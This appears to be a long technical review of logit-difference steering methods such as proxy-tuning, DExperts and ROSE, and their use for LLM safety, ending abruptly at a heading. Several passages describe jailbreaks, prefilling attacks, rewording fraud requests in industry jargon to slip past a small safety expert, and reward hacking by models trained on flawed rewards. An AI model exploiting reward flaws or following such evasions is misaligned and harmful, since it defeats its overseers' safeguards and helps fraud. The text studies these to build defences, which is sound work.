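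Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried to give a small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the style of chosen texts by adjusting its logits with statistics on which words follow which. For *Don Quixote*, the perplexity of the output improved from 43 without steering to 21 at a weight of 0.1, but passed 1,500 at 0.8. With news headlines it reached at least 25,000 at the highest weights, and with scientific abstracts it was already above 6,000 at 0.15. Greater weights also did not bring more of the wanted style. Yet the average change to the probabilities at each step was at most 0.064 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, which fits the idea that small changes build on one another as the text grows.

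Ahmed's figures should not be applied to safety methods, because the setting is different and the adjustment is flawed. It adds a multiple of a log-probability, which is never positive, to the logits of tokens that occur in the style statistics and leaves all other tokens unchanged. This lowers the tokens it is supposed to favour relative to the rest, which may explain why the share of output words from the news corpus's common vocabulary fell from 83% to 45%. Using the difference between two models avoids this flaw, because the difference can raise logits as well as lower them.

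### When the reward itself is wrong

Verbatim copying in the rewriting task has another cause. The reward is flawed, and a large weight exaggerates the flaw. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a deliberately crude reward for news summaries, which gave a summary 0 if it was between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise. As λ rose, more summaries had the right length, but their quality fell. The same happened to models retrained with a weaker penalty, so the method was accurately reproducing a failure of retraining.

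Language models can also exploit less obvious flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model being trained learned to produce apologies, and continued until the training collapsed. This happened during reinforcement learning, not generation, but a large weight would exaggerate the same kind of flaw in a safety-tuned model that had learned to favor the word "Sorry" over the refusal itself.

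Xie and colleagues used a small tuned and untuned pair to steer a larger version of the image model Stable Diffusion, and tried weights from 0.5 to 8. As the weight increased, five of their six quality scores rose and then fell, and the sixth, for legible text, levelled off. For most rewards, the score peaked at a weight between 2 and 4. When the reward was based on people's preferences between pictures, high weights produced gaudy, high-contrast colours. When the reward was for placing the right objects in the right positions, they produced plain white backgrounds. An image model like this has no vocabulary of rare tokens that a weight could promote by accident, so the result is evidence that a flawed reward can do harm by itself.

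This rise and fall appears in other methods that optimise a learned reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that earlier work found it inevitable for a broad class of methods applied during generation, such as writing several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. That result is a good reason to expect that a logit difference will turn harmful at some point, and to look for that point with a measure other than the reward. It does not show where the point is.

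### Boosting only likely tokens

The usual remedy for stray tokens is to limit which tokens the logit difference can promote. DExperts discards the steered model's improbable tokens before applying the logit difference. Liu and colleagues generated the credit card replies with a standard filter that keeps at most 50 tokens, but they applied it to the combined distribution, after a large weight could already have moved a stray token into the top 50.

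Berdoz and colleagues use an extreme form of this remedy. Their method keeps every token with at least a tenth of the probability of the tuned model's most likely token, then picks the one with the highest ratio of tuned to reference probability. Under greedy decoding, this is equivalent to using the general rule with an infinite weight. They report that such a rule typically produces degenerate text without the cutoff. Their method outscored ordinary greedy decoding on all six preference datasets they tried. The best cutoff was between about 0.1 and 0.2, and they used 0.1 throughout.

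They also asked 40 people to compare replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Reward model's score | Rating from human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, greedy decoding | 8.45 | 1524 |
| Fixed weight of 4 | 10.03 | 1513 |
| Highest ratio, with cutoff | 13.71 | 1610 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, so a higher number means that a method won more of its comparisons. People preferred the method with the cutoff to the tuned model 59% of the time. The reward model also scored the fixed weight of 4 well above the tuned model, but people rated the two about equal. The study had only 502 judgments, so small gaps in the ratings mean little, but this disagreement is still a reason not to choose a weight by a reward model's score alone. The method had mixed results on models trained with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and Berdoz and colleagues limit their main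 claim to direct preference optimization.

A cutoff can also remove good tokens. In the fraud example, the steered model's most likely token is "Sure", at 67%. A cutoff at a tenth of that, 6.7%, removes the stray fragment but keeps "Sorry", which is at 9%. A cutoff at a fifth, 13%, removes "Sorry" too. A successful jailbreak creates this problem by making a refusal improbable under the steered model. SafeDecoding therefore also uses the expert's predictions to select candidate tokens.

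The useful token is sometimes very unlikely. In one proxy-tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues steered large base models with a small model they had trained on mathematics problems whose solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. Only the small model was trained on this format, yet more than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions followed it. A strict cutoff based on the base model's probabilities could have blocked the hash signs.

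Mitchell and colleagues tested a gentler filter. Their combination of a small pair and a large base model can also be written as

small tuned probability × (large base probability ÷ small base probability)

The ratio in brackets brings in the large model's knowledge, but it can become very large for a token to which the small base model gives almost no probability. The filter selects the small tuned model's most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, p. Tokens outside this group stay available, but the software sets their ratio to 1, so the large model cannot boost them.

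| Filter | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

By GPT-4's count, the best filter setting prevented about one error per 90 prompts, while the stricter settings added about one per 20, plausibly because they blocked correct tokens that the large model favored and the small one did not. In an example from the same paper, the small tuned model can identify a question as asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born but cannot supply the city. If the right city falls outside the small model's likely tokens, the large model can no longer raise its probability. The unfiltered method did almost as well as the best filter, so stray tokens were at most a minor problem for these models at a weight of 1.

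### One weight for every prompt

In the fraud example, the steered model scores "Sure" 2 points above "Sorry", while the logit difference favours "Sorry" by 3.5 points. "Sorry" therefore overtakes "Sure" at a weight of 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.57. Both gaps change with the prompt, so this threshold does too.

Suppose a jailbreak makes the steered model much more likely to comply, so that the first gap grows from 2 to 7. "Sorry" now needs a weight of 2. If the jailbreak also partly works on the expert, the second gap might shrink from 3.5 to 1, and the weight would have to be 7. If the expert favours "Sorry" no more than the anti-expert does, no positive weight is enough.

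Now suppose a user asks a harmless question about killing a frozen computer program, and the steered model favours answering by 3 points. If the expert is a little too cautious about the word "kill" and the difference favours "Sorry" by 2, the model will refuse at any weight above 1.5. A weight of 2, chosen to stop the first jailbreak, would block this question too. A sweep can find the weight with the best average over a set of prompts, but it cannot find one that stops the jailbreak and still lets the model answer this question.

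The best weight also depends on the models, because one unit of weight represents the change made by a different training run in each pair. The two Reddit summarisers shared a task and a nominal penalty, yet the best weight was above 1 for one and below 1 for the other. A weight that worked for one pair is therefore at best a starting point for another.

### A dial inside one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, built the control over alignment strength into a single network. They copied the first layer in the network's stack, placed the copy in front of the stack, and set some of the copy's parameters to zero so that it initially passed its input through unchanged. They then ran preference training on only the new layer and kept the others frozen.

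To generate text, the software runs the input through the network twice, once with the added layer to get the tuned logits and once without it to get the reference logits. It then mixes the two with a weight λ, as before. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the added layer holds about 2% of the parameters, so the software doesn't need to store a second model. Both passes must still go through all the remaining layers, and the software must keep intermediate results for each.

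The researchers tested four models at weights from 0 to 2. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a fixed set of rival replies, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| λ | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first question | MT-Bench, follow-up | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8% |
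| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5% |

The best weight, λ, is 2 for first questions, 0.5 for follow-up questions and 0 for mathematics, but it also depends on the model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was still improving on Arena-Hard at λ = 2 and did best at mathematics at λ = 1. None of the tests measured refusals of harmful requests, so they are better evidence of a strong weight's side effects than of its value for safety.

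Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor follow-up answers to the preference data, which contained only single exchanges. A larger weight made the model better at following a single instruction but worse at keeping track of a conversation. To check this, they trained a Qwen model on longer conversations before the preference training. Its follow-up score then fell only from 7.48 at λ = 0.5 to 7.06 at λ = 2.

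Changing the weight during the conversation also helped, with no extra training. The original model scored 5.58 on follow-up questions with λ = 2 throughout. Keeping λ = 2 for the first answer and lowering it to 0.3 for the second raised the score to 7.71, higher than at any single weight tested.

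## Moving safety from a small tuned model to a large untuned one

Zhu and colleagues still had to train a new layer for the model they wanted to adjust. Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning need no training of the large model, because they take the whole change from a small, already tuned model. The main experiments used open models from 2023, mostly Meta's Llama 2. They give good evidence that these methods can make a large base model behave like a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they make it safe.

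### What each model contributes

The large base model has learned the most facts, but it may not treat the request as something to answer. The small safety-tuned model has learned to answer or refuse, but its factual knowledge is poorer. The small base model has roughly the same factual gaps as the small tuned model but has not been trained as an assistant. Subtracting its logits from the small tuned model's should therefore cancel the shared gaps and leave only the effect of the training.

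The question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, from Mitchell and colleagues, shows how this works. With invented logits for three possible answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Logit difference | Combined logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 4 |
| Beijing | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1955 | 3.5 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |

Alone, the large base model assigns a probability of 61% to "1955" and 37% to "Paris". The year is true of Ma but doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model gives the year almost no probability and splits evenly between the two cities. The combination gives "Paris" 93%. Because the logit difference is the same for both cities, the combination keeps the large model's relative probabilities for them.

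This works only to the extent that the small models' gaps cancel. If tuning had also made the small model more confident about Beijing, the difference would pass that error on to the large model.

The same sum can also be read as the small tuned model plus the contrast between the two base models, as in the filter test described earlier. That contrast added little when Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 base models with a 7B model specialised in Python. On one programming benchmark, the steered 70B model solved 70.7% of the problems within ten attempts, against 68.9% for the small specialist alone. On the other, it solved 50.6% against the specialist's 53.6%. The steered 13B model did worse than the specialist on both. Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale helps little once a model has specialised.

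### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues steered the 13B and 70B base models with the 7B chat model as the expert and the 7B base model as the anti-expert. They compared the results with Meta's own chat models of the same sizes, which Meta had tuned directly. These are the scores at 70B, with the small expert's own scores for comparison:

| Test | 7B expert alone | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
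|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM, correct answers | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

AlpacaFarm is a set of 805 open-ended instructions. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the tested model's reply to one from an older OpenAI model. GSM is a set of arithmetic word problems. The TruthfulQA score for open answers is the share that were both true and informative.

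The last column divides the steered model's improvement over the base model by the directly tuned model's improvement. Liu and colleagues average this ratio over the five settings and report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap at 70B and 91% at 13B. (The published 70B scores give about 87%.) Proxy-tuning gained barely half as much as direct tuning on arithmetic but more than direct tuning on TruthfulQA's open answers, and that excess adds about four points to the average. Two of the five settings also come from the same set of questions.

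The baseline also makes the method look more effective than it is. Liu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, because the chat models had trouble following the examples' format. Base models usually need careful prompting to recognise a task at all, so the 70B base model's scores of 3.7% and 9.6% are weak evidence of what it can do.

A user who has the small expert could run it alone, so its scores are a more demanding baseline. Measured from that baseline, the steered 70B model gained 70% of the possible improvement on AlpacaFarm, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on multiple choice. It beat the small expert on every test except ToxiGen, where neither produced a toxic reply.

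The arithmetic shortfall depends partly on the expert. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model specifically on these problems and used it to steer the 70B base model, accuracy rose to 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the 7B model alone and 67.9% for a 70B model trained the same way. The difference in size between the expert and the steered model also seems to matter. With the general chat expert, the steered 13B model closed about 77% of its arithmetic gap, compared with 53% at 70B. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found, in their work on reasoning, that less of the benefit carries over when the steered model is much larger than the pair.

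The steered model beat direct tuning only on open-ended TruthfulQA answers. At 70B, 92.3% of its answers were truthful, against 85.8% for Meta's chat model. Hedging probably doesn't explain the gain, because 92.8% of the steered model's answers were informative, one percentage point fewer than the chat model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning overwrites some of what a model has learned, while steering preserves it.

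### Why ToxiGen says little about jailbreaks

The fall from 67.4% to 0% is the paper's most striking safety result, but the test is easy for any model trained as an assistant. Liu and colleagues sampled 200 prompts for each of 14 demographic groups. Each prompt is a list of hateful sentences about one group, and the model is told to complete it. A base model usually adds another hateful sentence. In the paper's example, the steered 13B model declined and wrote that everyone deserves dignity.

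These prompts don't disguise the harm the way a jailbreak would. The 7B expert scored 0.0% alone, so the test also can't show whether combining it with a larger model increases or reduces safety.

The scoring is also narrow, because a classifier judged only whether the text was toxic, and generation stopped at the first line break. Polite, well-organised instructions for a fraud would probably pass such a classifier, as would an empty reply. The result is good evidence that proxy-tuning stops a base model from imitating abuse in its prompt, but neither this setting nor any of the other four measures an attack success rate.

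### Style, hedging and refusals in one difference

To see what the small pair was changing, Liu and colleagues took each token that the steered 13B model ranked first and measured how much its probability had risen from the base model's. Among words that occurred at least 100 times on TruthfulQA, the ten with the largest average rise were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal".

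Most of these words belong to stock phrases. "Provide" came most often from "I cannot provide", which opens a refusal. "Common" came from "is a common myth", "several" from "depending on several factors", and "It" from "It's important to". "Here" typically began a list. The logit difference therefore contributes to refusals, corrections, hedges and formatting, and a single weight scales them all. A developer who raises the weight to get more refusals should expect more hedging too, which may be why informativeness peaked at a low weight in the sweep described earlier.

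*Diff Mining*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a trained model's logits with those of its base model to find out what the training taught. It reports that the most strongly promoted and suppressed tokens can identify the training even on unrelated text. This is further evidence that the logit difference between a chat model and its base will carry over the rest of the chat model's training, including parts that have nothing to do with safety.

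In the arithmetic problems, Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of each equation. Steering raised probabilities by an average of 0.131 on the left side, which sets out the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, which gives the result. They take this as a sign that steering contributes more to reasoning than to facts, which is consistent with the idea that the large model's knowledge survives. But the result of a calculation is also easier to predict than the choice of calculation, so there was probably less room for its probability to rise.

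Steering changed the top-ranked token at 13.5% of positions in arithmetic, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. The changes were most frequent near the start of a reply, but steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once steering stopped. A steered model that is already safety-tuned shouldn't have this problem, since it can finish a reply properly without steering.

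### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate differences

If the difference between one tuned model and its untuned version transfers more behavior than a developer wants, the developer can train two small models on narrower goals, as Mitchell and colleagues did with the helpful and harmless copies of Llama 2 7B described earlier. They used direct preference optimization to train one copy on the helpfulness ratings in an Anthropic dataset and the other on the harmlessness ratings.

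The mixtures traced a frontier between helpfulness and the share of harmful replies. The two goals conflict on requests such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars, where any reply that helps the user is harmful. The 70B base model improved the whole frontier, making the mixtures more helpful for the same share of harmful replies. This evaluation is closer to a safety test than ToxiGen because the replies had to be useful as well as harmless. However, the prompts came from an ordinary dialogue dataset, not from people trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

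In the paper's other main experiment, Mitchell and colleagues tested how the size of the base model and the size of the tuned model each affect the results. They used three model families and 256 prompts from each of two datasets. They compared the small and large tuned models with a large base model steered by a small pair and a small base model steered by a large pair. The large base with the small pair achieved nearly 70% of the large tuned model's gain in factual accuracy over the small tuned model. The small base with the large pair tended to gain more in helpfulness.

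GPT-4 counted the factual errors. On a sample of 100 replies, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained any error, but when the researchers carefully checked 30 disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%. They did not run a similar check on its judgments of harm.

The result on helpfulness is a reason for caution about safety. If a larger tuned model is better at working out what a user wants, it may also be better at recognizing harmful requests, and a pair of small models could not supply that ability. The experiment did not test this directly.

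### Newer models and other families

*Logit Grafting* applied the same idea to more recent models in 2026. Adding the logit difference between a tuned and an untuned 1.5B model to a 7B base model of the same family recovered 84–92% of the accuracy gap to the fully tuned 7B model on mathematics benchmarks. That is far better than the 53% proxy-tuning recovered on arithmetic, but the large model was less than five times the size of the small one, compared with ten times for proxy-tuning, and the models and their training also differed.

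The difference changed only 4–13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the large model's next-token prediction was uncertain. On most alignment and truthfulness evaluations, judges preferred the combination to the small tuned model. A 1.5B Qwen pair raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on arithmetic problems by 15%, using a mapping between the two vocabularies. These main results cover mathematics, preference and truthfulness, but not resistance to jailbreaks.

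*Nudging* (2024) directly uses the link with uncertainty. The large base model generates the text, but a small tuned model supplies a word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold. The two models exchange text instead of logits, so they can have different vocabularies. The method has a safety weakness because the small model cannot intervene when the base model is confident about the next step of a harmful answer.

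A more exact way to handle mismatched vocabularies is to combine the models byte by byte. A byte is a unit of stored text, and an English letter takes up one. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* finds every sequence of tokens that could cover the text so far, groups them by the next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model then has the same short list of possible next bytes, so the usual subtraction works.

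With a 1B pair of OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, the method steered Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Small expert | Large base | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 33.5% | 0.88% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 51.9% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 35.2% | 27.8% | 59.5% |

The combination was far better than either model alone on the two tests that depend on knowledge and reasoning, but it only matched the small expert on AlpacaEval 2, which mainly rewards following instructions well. Mitchell and colleagues found a similar pattern. Byte-level generation is slower than token-level generation because it needs a step for each byte, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

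*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) transferred a more complicated behaviour in the same way. A 1.5B expert, trained to reason at length and to check and correct its own steps, steered the 32B Qwen2.5 model. The larger model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems rose from 32.3% to 40.2%, although the expert scored only 32.5% alone. A 32B model trained directly on long reasoning reached 57.2%, so steering closed about a third of the gap between the untuned and trained 32B models.

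Steering from the first token made the text repetitive, so Zhang and colleagues let the large model write its first 100 tokens without steering. Steering for reasoning can start that late, but steering toward a refusal usually has to start earlier. By the hundredth token, a model that has agreed to help with a fraud may already be explaining how to commit it, so a safety method would need another way to prevent the repetition.

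### What a small expert misses

If the small tuned model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, its training to be helpful still affects the logit difference, but its refusal training has little effect.

Suppose that a user rewrites a request for help with a fraud in the jargon of the payments industry. The large base model treats it as a forum post, which would probably continue with "Thanks in advance". Its logits are 0 for "Sorry", 1 for "Here" and 3 for "Thanks". The small tuned model responds as if to an ordinary business question, so the logit differences are 0.5, 2 and −3. (These numbers are invented.) Steering raises the probability of "Here" from 11% to 88%, but that of "Sorry" only from 4% to 7%. The large model is now likely to help with the fraud, and it can give details that the small model could not, because it has learned more about the subject.

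Small models do have such blind spots. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested whether models still refused harmful requests when the wording changed but the intent did not. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about the size of the model that *Logit Grafting* used, fulfilled 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% when they were rewritten in the most effective of 20 styles. A developer who tested only the original wording would think this model was a fairly good safety expert.

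*SafeTune* (2026) found that the 0.8B version of Qwen3.5 was the most susceptible of the models tested, giving at least one harmful reply to 102 of 137 prompts. When asked how to build a fake banking site to steal friends' passwords, its reply opened with a refusal and then explained how to make the site. If this model were used as the expert that steers a larger model, it could supply a convincing opening refusal and then stop steering the larger model away from harmful content.

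Neither paper used its small models to steer a larger one. The arithmetic implies that the large model would inherit the blind spots, but how often this would happen in practice is an open question. The danger is greatest when the large model is a base model, because it has no refusal training of its own. A large safety-tuned model would add its own tendency to refuse, though a difference that favours "Here" could still weaken it.

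### Access to the scores

Proxy-tuning needs the steered model's logits for the whole vocabulary, but not its parameters. Log-probabilities work equally well, because they differ from logits by the same amount for every token. Few services provide either for the whole vocabulary.

*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists the documented limits on how many log-probabilities services return at each token position: at most 20 for OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, and at most five for Alibaba's Qwen service. Many services return none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested log-probabilities from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers, and got them from only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded, or 23%. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes a GPT-5 series error message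 that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

A short list may leave out the tokens that matter most for safety. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) simulated a list of only the top 20 tokens and found that 2–3% of its refusal words were visible. That somewhat overstates the problem for steering, since a reply needs only one suitable word to begin a refusal. But if a jailbreak has pushed every such word out of the top 20, the software has no score to add the difference to.

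Liu and colleagues tried the method on a closed model, GPT-3.5, when OpenAI showed the top five log-probabilities. They used a 7B expert trained on relevant articles, and multiple-choice questions about recent news so that only the letters A to D mattered. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. They could not go beyond a single token because the service did not let them continue a partial reply. The result shows that a weak pair can improve a stronger closed model a little, but it doesn't show that anyone could steer a whole reply this way. In practice, the method is for people who run the large model themselves.

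### Time and memory

Steering a 70B model with a pair of 7B models adds 14 billion parameters, or 20%. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it increased generation time by more than 20%. The directly tuned 70B model took 56 seconds to write 512 tokens, and the steered one took 88. At 13B, the times were 16 and 42 seconds. Across all their tests, the steered model took about 1.5 times as long as the directly tuned one at 70B and 2.4 times as long at 13B.

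Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time on separate processors was about as fast as an ordinary tuned model, but it used three processors instead of one. Zhang and colleagues also ran their models one after another, and with a pair of 1.5B models and a 32B model they generated about 25% fewer tokens per second.

Combining models requires extra computation for every reply, while training is done only once. For a set of trivia questions, Liu and colleagues needed 30 hours to train a 7B expert in full and 459 hours to train the 70B model on the same hardware, even with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The LoRA model was also more accurate on those questions. An organisation that expects heavy use may therefore do better to train the large model, if it can.

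Mitchell and colleagues recovered much of the lost time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The small tuned model drafts a block of tokens. The two base models then each score the whole block in one pass, which is much faster than scoring the tokens one at a time. The software computes the combined distribution at every position, keeps the draft up to the first token the combination would not have chosen, replaces that token, and begins a new draft. The resulting text is the same as the slower procedure would have produced.

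Drafting works well here because the small tuned model and the combination agree on most tokens. Drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed on one set of questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second. Drafting 16 at a time was slightly slower. The directly tuned 70B model generated 9.3 tokens a second without drafting, though drafting could speed it up too.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

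When the combination rejects many of the small model's drafts, the models disagree, which may mean the request is harmful. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) based a defence on this in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. Their large models were already safety-tuned but easy to defeat with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful reply and the model continues. The small expert model was TinyLlama, a 1.1B chat model they had trained to recover from such openings.

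Wang and colleagues first mixed the probabilities of TinyLlama and Llama 2 13B at a fixed weight. A high weight on TinyLlama badly damaged the large model's arithmetic, and a low weight left it open to the attack. Wang and colleagues blame the difference in capability between the two models. However, their formula subtracts the large model's own probabilities from TinyLlama's instead of using a small anti-expert. The difference therefore includes everything TinyLlama has failed to learn as well as its safety training. Proxy-tuning subtracts a small base model's outputs to remove that capability gap, so the experiment shows what goes wrong without a matched pair more than it shows a fault in proxy-tuning. A closer test would subtract the outputs of TinyLlama from before its extra safety training.

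The method changes the mixture during the reply. The software counts how many of TinyLlama's drafted tokens are kept in each group of seven. While the share is high, it gives TinyLlama a weight of 0.3 and considers mainly tokens that both models rank highly. When the share falls, it raises the weight to 0.8 and considers the top tokens of either model, so that the system can produce a refusal even if the large model gives it a low probability.

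When an attack supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful reply, the method cut its success rate on Llama 2 13B from 32% to 5%. The arithmetic score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, still dropped from 32.3 to 26.5. On Vicuna, a less secure 7B model, the attack success rate fell from 69% to 10%, lower than the 27% that Wang and colleagues got by training Vicuna directly. But the method did slightly worse on Vicuna than direct training against three other kinds of jailbreak, perhaps because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles.

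Like proxy-tuning, the method requires the two models to share a vocabulary. Drafting made it faster than running the large model alone. Each token took 0.71 times as long with a 13B large model and about 0.9 times as long with a 7B one, which is closer in size to the small model.

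## Subtracting a model or prompt made to be harmful

A small safety-tuned expert helps only with requests that it detects as harmful. Another approach is to train or prompt a model to produce harmful text, then steer generation away from what it would write. Making such a model takes little effort. In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a usable toxic model in about three minutes, and later researchers needed only a different system prompt. But a harmful model's predictions also reflect grammar and facts, and careless subtraction removes those along with the harm.

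### Toxic comments and GPT-2

DExperts dates from 2021, before chatbots were common. It aimed to stop GPT-2 from continuing innocent sentences offensively, so its experiments involved no refusals. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They trained one copy of GPT-2 as the anti-expert, using about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and another as the expert, using 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They set α to 2.

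Each method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, labeled each continuation as toxic or not, and a larger GPT-2 model measured perplexity.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52% | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46% | 41 |
| GPT-2 with the toxic model only | 19% | 52 |
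| GPT-2 with both, small pair | 12% | 38 |
| GPT-2 with both, large pair | 13% | 32 |

The non-toxic expert was barely better than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two comment models. The small pair, with 124 million parameters per model, reduced toxicity as much as the large pair but hurt fluency more.

Human raters also compared single continuations for 120 prompts. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 ten percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. The gap is modest partly because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with either model.

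With an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments, the method reduced toxicity roughly as much as the best earlier method that Liu and colleagues tested. The large pair also worked on Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, for which OpenAI then returned the top 100 log-probabilities, and lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. The main drawback was slower generation. A continuation took 0.33 seconds with the large pair and 0.19 seconds with the small one, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

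### Why the two models should match

The toxic model's text is more insulting than GPT-2's and reads more like website comments. Subtracting the toxic model from GPT-2 steers the output away from both traits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on any kind of comment raises the logit of "I" by 1, because commenters often write about themselves, and that toxic comments use the word no more than others do. Comment training also raises the logit of an insult by 1, and toxic comments raise it by 3 more. Using the toxic model alone with α = 2 lowers the insult's logit by 8, but it also lowers the logit of "I" by 2, which divides its odds by about 7. With the matched pair, both models raise the logit of "I" by the same amount, so it doesn't change, while the insult's logit still falls by 6.

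The measured loss of fluency fits this explanation. The text also became less varied. The score for distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73 with the toxic model alone, but only to 0.84 with the large pair.

Subtracting an anti-expert also moves the output away from some text without moving it toward a particular alternative. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with models trained on positive and negative film reviews, using prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. Subtracting only the negative model made 4% of the continuations positive, while also adding the positive model made 36% positive. The comparison is not exact because the second method used a higher weight, 3.2 instead of 2. Still, text can become less like a bad review by changing the subject, and a reply can become less like instructions for fraud without becoming a refusal.

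### One model under two system prompts

A chat model can act as its own anti-expert. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the same model twice at each step, with the same request but different system prompts. One prompt asked for safe, respectful and honest answers. The other, called the reverse prompt, described a dishonest assistant that must answer every question, "ignoring religious, moral, and legal constraints". The method subtracts α times the reverse prompt's logits from the safe prompt's logits and picks the highest-scoring token. Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.5 for written replies and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

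They tested ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from the Alpaca, Vicuna, Chinese-Alpaca, InternLM and Qwen families. On two sets of harmful questions, ChatGPT judged these shares of Alpaca's replies to be harmless:

| Model and test | Safe prompt | Reverse prompt | Safe minus reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, DangerousQA | 69.0% | 24.0% | 76.5% |
| Alpaca 7B, HarmfulQA | 66.7% | 36.8% | 75.5% |
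| Alpaca 13B, DangerousQA | 71.5% | 18.0% | 85.0% |
| Alpaca 13B, HarmfulQA | 60.3% | 26.4% | 74.3% |

Alpaca had no specific safety training, which left plenty of room for improvement. Gains elsewhere were smaller, averaging about one percentage point on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen's 7B chat model already scored 89% on CValues, a Chinese test of responsible values, and gained only 0.06 points. Choosing the responsible option from a list is also a different skill from refusing a request. Zhong and colleagues tried a jailbreak prompt on Llama 2 chat, and ChatGPT preferred the new replies more often than the old ones, but this comparison doesn't measure how often the jailbreak succeeded.

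The method did little harm to general ability in two 7B models. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, changed by at most 0.2 points. Win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, rose by about 5 points for one model and about 6 for the other. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reverse prompt also brings out bad answers to ordinary questions, which is plausible because it instructs the model to be unhelpful and to feel free to share false information.

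Much of the benefit may come from exaggerating the safe prompt instead of opposing the harmful one. Alpaca 7B gave harmless replies to 25% of DangerousQA with no system prompt and 24% with the reverse prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried a nonsense prompt about a "pineapple-scented" juggler. Subtracting the model's outputs under this prompt raised Alpaca's CValues score by 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the harmful prompt, but brought no improvement on SafetyBench. Across several prompts tested on CValues, those that lowered the model's score more when used alone helped more when subtracted.

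The method needs no training and no second model in memory, but every request goes through the model twice. The exact wording of the reverse prompt seems to matter little, since all eight of ChatGPT's rewrites of it improved Vicuna's CValues score.

### Training the prompts

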